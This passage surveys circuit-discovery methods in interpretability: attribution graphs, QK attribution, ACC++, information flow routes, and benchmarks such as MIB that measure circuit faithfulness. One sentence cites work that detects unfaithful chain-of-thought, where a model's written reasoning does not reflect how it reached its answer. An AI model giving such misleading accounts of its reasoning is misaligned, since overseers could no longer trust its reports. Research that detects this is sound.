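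Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on other features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ranking. This supports using the graphs to choose which features to test, though some of the agreement is probably automatic.

They also applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders didn't solve the problem and were slightly worse in some tests, although they reconstructed the MLPs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, so the discrepancy isn't specific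 to the cross-layer design.

The tests therefore address only part of the criticism. They can confirm a step that the graph includes, as replacing Texas with California did, but they can't reveal a step for which the transcoder has no feature, as in the toy network. A graph that runs straight from the prompt to the answer is harder to check than one with intermediate steps, because an experimenter can't perturb steps that the graph leaves out. Comparing the direct graph with one from per-layer transcoders could suggest where to look for missing steps.

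### Open tools and newer uses

Few researchers can train a large cross-layer transcoder, so the method spread mainly through shared tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced Circuit Tracer, a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote most of it. The library first supported small Gemma and Llama models with per-layer transcoders, and later added Qwen3-4B and cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs.

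The research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 continues a date range with a later year. According to Neuronpedia, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs. In April 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced circuit tracing with attention, which builds on *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

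Zhuo and colleagues released the weights of their transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base in November 2026. It uses a fixed total number of features, but the number can vary between layers. On 100 prompts, its graphs had an average completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62. The replacement score was 0.58 when each layer had to use the same number of features. Fixing the total also let them skip inactive features during training, which made each step 2.9 times as fast. They write that the cost of training still kept them from trying larger sizes.

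Other researchers have adapted the graphs to new questions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses features only for what changed when a base model became a reasoning model. It leaves the rest of the base model in place, so an edge in its graphs can include indirect effects through the base model's MLPs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected words in a model's written reasoning, to help detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

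The method also works on models that process images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to apply it to models that process both images and text, and human experts simplify each graph into a final circuit. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) adapts cross-layer transcoders to models that process only images.

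*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, influence shifted from the text part of the network to the image part as the image took shape. The researchers also used the graphs to choose features for correcting a colour bias. These corrected the bias more often than features chosen because they were active together, and destroyed the pictured object less often. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they still destroyed about a third of the objects.

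Published examples for commercial models include further work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Vignette* (August 2025), Kauvar used a single graph to study how the model's answer changes when its instructions tell it to be a preschool student.

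## Explaining why attention looks where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another. On some prompts, that choice is most of the task. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph had a direct edge from the "B" token to the output. But if the model had wrongly answered "C", the graph would presumably have had the same kind of edge from "C". In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write that all the interesting logic in a multiple-choice question is in choosing which answer to attend to.

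### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score for two positions is the dot product of a query and a key. If x_q is the stream vector at the attending position and x_k the one at the position it might attend to, then

score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k

Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each stream vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and direction dᵢ at the query position, and feature j has activation bⱼ and direction dⱼ at the key position. Multiplying out the two sums gives

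score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

The numbers in this example are invented. An "answer due" feature has an activation of 2 at the final position, and the bias counts as a constant 1. All three years activate a "year" feature at 2, but only 1945 activates a "correct answer" feature, at 1.

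| Query side | Key side | Weight of the pair | Term at 1945 | Term at 1776 or 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "answer due" | "correct answer" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "answer due" | "year" | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| bias | "correct answer" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bias | "year" | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Total score | | | 4 | 1 |

The softmax turns scores of 4, 1 and 1 into attention shares of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Without the "correct answer" feature, all three scores would be 1 and each year would get a third of the attention. The pair "answer due" and "year" contributes as much to the score at 1945 as the top pair, but it doesn't affect the attention shares because it adds 2 to all three scores.

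In the real model, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the query bias and with features indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The relevant heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for one. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could only partly explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

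### Adding heads to the graph

To use these terms in a graph, a researcher also needs to know which heads carry each edge. Draye and colleagues point out that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t one layer later, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading:

loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(t, s)

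Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and A_h(t, s) is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

The formula works only if an edge passes through at most one head. In an ordinary attribution graph, an edge can span many layers, with too many possible chains of heads to score each one. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using residual-stream features at every layer as nodes, so that each edge spans one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

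A reader can select an edge in the graph, see which heads carry it, and list the feature pairs behind each head's attention. This was essential for the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", but answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Similar features on "banana" led to the answer in both cases, so the features alone didn't explain the difference, but different heads carried the edges. The banana–yellow pair raised the attention scores of the "concordance heads" and lowered those of the "discordance heads", while the banana–red pair did the opposite.

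When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls a banana's colour and then compares it with the stated colour. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Neuronpedia's tool for circuit tracing with attention draws graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced it in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026). Its method comes from the OpenMOSS group and replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. The attention nodes are Lorsa units, which substitute for attention heads. These units are sparsely active, and each writes in a single direction. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had already combined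 Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, but that model was too limited to show much else.

For each Lorsa node, the Neuronpedia tool lists the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention. It also lists the top individual features, scoring each by the sum of its contributions across all its partners. In the table above, "correct answer" would score 2 + 1 = 3. The announcement shows a graph for the Dallas question but doesn't report how closely such graphs match the original model.

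### ACC++: tracing attention from the model's own weights

QK attribution depends on trained features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers one way to find query and key features without any training. ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead gets its directions from the query-key matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into paired directions, uₖ for the query and vₖ for the key, each pair with a strength σₖ:

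score = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · x_q)(vₖ · x_k)

Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pairs to consider. ACC++ then traces a prompt as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each head among them, take a token pair to which it pays strong attention.
2. Split the stream vector at the attending token into the outputs of earlier components, and project each output onto each query direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 × 64 = 9,216 candidates on the query side.
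3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention share after the softmax.
4. Remove candidates, largest first, until the share falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges into the head.
5. Do the same on the key side, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that wrote these signals.

All of this takes one forward pass, because the removals only require recalculating one head's attention. It needs no corrupted prompt or replacement model.

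Using the share after the softmax excludes signals that raise every position's score equally, like the "year" pair in the example. An earlier version used a linear approximation and chose components and directions separately. On the IOI task, its graphs averaged 639 edges in GPT-2 small and 7,086 in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ reduced these averages to 154 and 215.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model label the signals. A label passed if a second check matched it to the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than to random text. This test is fairly lenient. Labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

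ACC++ edges explain where heads attend, but the trace doesn't continue back through the MLPs. On the Dallas question, Franco and colleagues found that a head in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B attends from the last token to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end. Their description of the route doesn't include a "Texas" step, but the model may still take one, because an MLP could have looked up the state.

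### Families of IOI circuits

Each trace takes only one run, so researchers can compare circuits across many prompts. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI sentences with both orders of the names and 15 different wordings. They treated each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with its direction, and grouped circuits by Jaccard overlap.

GPT-2 small's circuits formed two families, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller families, grouped mostly by wording. We therefore can't assume that the prompt changes that matter in one model will matter in another.

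Much of the difference between GPT-2's two families is in the signals that reach one name mover, head 9 in layer 9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the name mover responds to more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A graph of only the participating heads would miss much of this difference, because the name mover is in both circuits.

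The same was true across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits from more closely related languages were more alike (a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance between languages), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Information flow routes

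An earlier method also traced prompts from a single run. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final vector at the last token and work backwards. Each vector y in the stream is a sum of incoming vectors, and they score each incoming vector z by how close it is to that sum:

proximity of z = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity. The method keeps connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and continues from their sources.

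Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1). The proximities are 4, 3 and 0, so the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. The last vector gets no share even though it lowers the second entry from 3 to 2. The method can therefore miss components that work against the result, as the negative name movers do.

Like attribution graphs, Ferrando and Voita's routes treat attention weights as constants, so they don't explain why attention looks where it does. Their method is general and fast, taking 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC. It found most of the known IOI heads, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. These general heads disappeared when the researchers compared the results with those for sentences containing three different names.

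Because they did not need corrupted prompts, they could also study ordinary text. In Llama 2, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers, and some heads that mattered little on general text were important for code or addition.

Later results have been mixed. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how models process different languages, used information flow routes alongside path patching and reported that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more generic components. Mueller and colleagues tested the method in MIB, where a score of 0 means a perfect match with the full model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.75 for random circuits. In Llama-3.1 it scored 0.83, worse than random circuits (0.74). Overall, it beat random circuits in 8 of 11 combinations of model and task.

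The test puts information flow routes at a disadvantage because it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, which EAP-IG uses and information flow routes do not. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, both methods ranked the true edges above the others equally well (0.71, where 0.5 is chance).

### Too many pairs, competing tokens and shared work

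An attention head is hard to describe in general because there are so many feature pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates how strongly each feature would attend to every other feature in a given head. With 32,768 features, that is over a billion pairs per head. A single prompt involves fewer pairs, but with 100 active features per token, each head still has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, that is about 173 million terms across all heads.

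Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify the problem by learning features that interact only in matched pairs, one on the query side and one on the key side. They couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features didn't help.

Competition between tokens also makes attention hard to explain. A head can attend to token A when it is present, and to token B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. The terms for B would then look the same whether or not the head attends to it. QK attribution gives the terms at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to search them by hand for important inhibitory effects. ACC++ accounts for the competing tokens when it removes a signal, but it explains only one token pair at a time. Luger, Kamath and colleagues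 (2026), who present a tool for exploring attention heads in *HeadVis*, say they have not yet studied this kind of priority rule.

Several heads may also share one behaviour. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt in which the model repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt". To stop the repetition, they had to change the inputs to roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating for the changes.

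Jermyn and colleagues found broader evidence by training sparse features to imitate an attention layer. When each feature could use only one head, the same accuracy usually required two to four times as many active features. An autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. This suggests that behaviours extend across both heads and layers. But as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

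Luger and colleagues also examined a single head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line of text and links the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that it linked the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

They also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, though they still can't describe its role precisely enough to test. A label based on one prompt's graph can therefore be much too narrow. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so researchers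 can now check such labels more widely.

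## Testing whether a graph accounts for the behaviour

Most tests of a circuit switch off everything outside it, usually by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. An attribution graph describes a copy of the model, so it also needs perturbation tests on the original.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness puts the result on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model:

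f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, usually the average logit difference, C is the circuit and ∅ is the empty circuit. In the Mary and John example, m(full) is 3.5. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Bob", m(∅) is 0.2. The circuits below are invented.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some useful heads | 2.9 | 2.7 / 3.3 = 0.82 |
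| Matches the model | 3.5 | 1 |
| Leaves out heads that work against "Mary" | 4.5 | 4.3 / 3.3 = 1.30 |
| Keeps mostly heads that work against "Mary" | −0.8 | −1.0 / 3.3 = −0.30 |

The third circuit chooses the name better than the model does, but it describes the model less accurately. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two purposes. A score of 1.30 is good if the aim is to find the parts that help with a task, but as wrong as 0.70 if the aim is to find every part that affects the answer.

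The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. If "Mary" replaces the second "John" instead, m(∅) is −3.4. A circuit with no preference between the names then has a faithfulness of 3.4 / 6.9, or 0.49.

High faithfulness shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour while the rest of the model is held at the substituted values. It doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit, or that every edge in the circuit is needed.

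### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues added two criteria when they tested their IOI circuit. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to the same damage. For every set K of components in the circuit C, this difference should be small:

|m(C without K) − m(model without K)|

Without the backup name movers, the IOI circuit may still be faithful, but it is incomplete. Removing the three name movers from this smaller circuit would leave almost nothing to raise the score of "Mary", whereas removing them from the full model lowers the logit difference by only 5%. When K is the whole circuit, the criterion requires the rest of the model to do no better than a fully ablated one.

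Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least one situation. There must be some K for which this difference is large:

|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|

The set K is there because of components like the backup heads, which change little until the name movers are gone.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers search for bad cases instead of checking every set. A single bad case shows that the circuit is incomplete, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Every part of a minimal circuit contributes to the behaviour, but a different circuit of the same size might account for it equally well.

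Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use a simpler measure of how much the model depends on a circuit, which they call "kill":

kill = (m(full) − m(full without C)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

A circuit can have a high kill score just because it contains parts that every task needs. The "net" score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 0.9 of its own task and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 of four others, its net score is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads with the highest EAP-IG scores matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but their net scores were negative on three, meaning that removing them damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were supposed to explain.

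### Keeping chosen edges or whole nodes

Researchers disagree about which edges to keep active, even when the circuit and metric are fixed. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit.

Suppose node A affects the output directly, which adds 2 to the metric, and through node B, which adds 1. The full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores 0. A discovery method has chosen only the edges A → B and B → output.

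| Evaluation | Edges left on | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | A → B, B → output | 1 | 0.33 |
| Source-level | A → B, B → output, A → output | 3 | 1 |

Source-level evaluation gives a perfect score to a circuit that lacks the most important edge. The problem is worse in a real model, where nodes have many more outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, choosing one of the embedding's 445 outgoing edges would keep all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

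In MIB, Mueller and colleagues prevent this by counting all of a node's outgoing edges towards the size of any circuit that includes the node. Circuits made of nodes did poorly under this rule because each node uses up so much of the permitted size.

### The details of the ablation

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one particular way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an experimenter has to make, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. It compares seven published studies, no two of which made the same choices.

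They then re-tested the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so the closest test of their claim ablates edges and treats each position separately. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

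The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 3, or 83%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 60% and 200%, which average 130%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

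The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute it. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

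### Models with a known circuit

A more direct test is to run a discovery method on a model whose circuit is already known. The compiler Tracr makes such models by turning a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models in the test where ACDC succeeded when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

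Miller and colleagues found that part of the problem was the answer key, the list of edges counted as correct. One of the models calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The edge from its input to its attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing this edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge is judged unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, and the edge is judged necessary. Conmy and colleagues had searched for the circuit using the first kind of ablation but checked the result against an answer key based on the second. When the answer key matched the ablation used in the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

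Compiled weights may look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench instead trains a model in a way that forces it to use a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues used this approach to make a six-layer model with a simplified IOI circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score |
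|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP with corrupted activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than guessing here, although it was among the best methods on the same task in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG with blended inputs, the best method on average in ordinary models, scored lower than five other methods, two of which are not in the table. A good score on a purpose-built model is therefore weak evidence about ordinary models, which aren't trained to keep a task inside a chosen set of edges. Known circuits are more useful for catching errors in a method or in the test, as with the x-counting model.

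### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits meet the standards that the word "circuit" implies. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
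- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Argument names in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

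The IOI and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. The induction and Python circuits come from much smaller transformers. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test is harsh on small, consistent differences. A circuit that always scored 3.4 where the model scored 3.5 would fail, because it would never outperform the model. But a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data didn't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one.

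Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing either circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when they ablated with corrupted activations, though not when they ablated with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

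Some later studies include such controls from the start. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". In each of four models, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen3-4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, and ablating the discovered circuits also disrupted the behaviour.

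Punzo and colleagues calculated faithfulness for each pair of prompts before averaging, which can produce the extreme values that Miller and colleagues saw. They avoided this by keeping only pairs on which the model's clean and corrupted scores differed by more than 0.5. They also dropped pairs on which the model didn't show the expected preference, which made up at least half of all pairs for every model. Their circuits therefore account for the model's successes on this task but may not explain its failures.

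### MIB: scoring methods at many circuit sizes

A single faithfulness score is a poor way to compare discovery methods, because larger circuits usually score higher. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. It also fixes the prompts, their corrupted versions and the metric, so the choices Miller and colleagues describe no longer cause scores to differ.

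The circuit tests use four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each model is tested only on tasks it can do. Final scores come from a private test set, whose IOI sentences contain names and objects that the public sentences don't.

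Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve, and MIB takes two areas from it:

- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

Three simple curves show how these behave.

| Faithfulness as the circuit grows | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
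| 0 up to half the edges, then rising steadily to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 up to half the edges, then falling steadily to 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Random circuits give roughly the second curve, because they reproduce almost none of the model's behaviour until they contain most of the model. The third curve is as far from the model as the second, but has the highest CPR.

The next table gives CMD and then CPR for several combinations of model and task. EAP-IG here is the version that blends inputs.

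| Model and task | Random | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1, harder science questions | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 |

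EAP's results for Qwen-2.5 seem contradictory because CPR and CMD evaluate different circuits. Mueller and colleagues choose the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and the largest absolute scores for CMD. EAP evidently found edges that mattered in Qwen-2.5 but was poor at identifying which ones helped.

Both methods were far better than chance on CMD. EAP-IG was the best overall, though plain EAP was closer to the model on the multiple-choice and science questions in Llama-3.1. Exact patching of every edge was too slow for most models. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, possibly because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it, or because testing edges one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many change together.

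### The 2025 shared task and later results

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. According to Arad and colleagues, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best CPR scores came from averaging the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. On IOI, this average had a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63. The integer program by Nikankin and colleagues, with its filters on the signs of scores, had some of the best CMD scores.

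No method improved every score. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' method raised CPR from 1.05 to 1.22, but its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Path scoring, which tied for the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, had a CMD of 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG scored 0.00. Averaging EAP with the two versions of EAP-IG lowered CPR on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 from 1.16 to 0.79.

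Small gains in these results are unreliable. The new methods' scores come from the private test set, but the baseline scores listed beside them match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' CPR of 1.89 in GPT-2 small seems to beat EAP-IG's 1.85, but EAP-IG also scored 1.89 on the private set.

The leading score has since risen sharply. In *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that their method, MAttr, was first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns one ranking of all components or edges. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, ablates everything ranked too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking to improve the output, so the ranking has to work at every size.

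A perfect match with the model gives a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 can't mean that the circuits resemble the model. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out everything that works against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far MAttr's circuits of heads and MLPs were from the full model on MIB's public test set. Their results correspond to an average CMD of about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. For comparison, random circuits of edges scored about 0.7 in Mueller and colleagues' tests. MAttr is therefore very good at finding parts that push towards the right answer, but these circuits are a poor account of how strongly the model prefers that answer.

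Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others, and because large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges, the ones people might be able to read, account for only a twentieth of the range of sizes. Their alternative measures how often the right answer still outscores the wrong one, and gives equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. Exceeding the model's logit difference does not raise the score.

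Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise give more weight to small circuits, and they count any faithfulness above 1 as 1. These choices can change which method scores better. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, they compared one method whose smallest circuits already worked with another whose circuits did nothing below about 1% of the components and then overshot a faithfulness of 1. The second method scored better on both CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and CMD (0.05 to 0.06), but the first scored better on their own measure (0.76 to 0.59).

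Methods also tend to do best on the test they train for. During training, MAttr ablates everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit, as the kill test does. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, MAttr had the higher faithfulness in eight, and JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in twelve. A study should report both tests, because a circuit that can produce a behaviour may differ from one whose removal destroys it.

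### Testing a stated algorithm

None of these scores measures whether a description of a component, such as "this head passes on the position of the repeated name", is correct, so a circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score even if every label on it is wrong.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a claim about what a circuit's components do by making every replacement the claim permits. Suppose the claim is that a head passes on only whether the right answer is the first or second name. The head's output on one sentence should then be interchangeable with its output on any other sentence where the right answer is in the same position, even if all the names differ. If swapping the outputs damages the model's performance, the head must be passing on something else that matters. The full method gives each path its own inputs, as path patching does, and Miller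 and colleagues say this is often intractable because there are so many paths.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is based on causal abstraction, the idea that matching swaps in the model and in an explicit algorithm should give the same answer. Mueller and colleagues use the example of 17 + 25, for which an algorithm that carries the one gives 42. Replacing that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer to 32. The model passes the test if replacing the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47 also changes its answer to 32.

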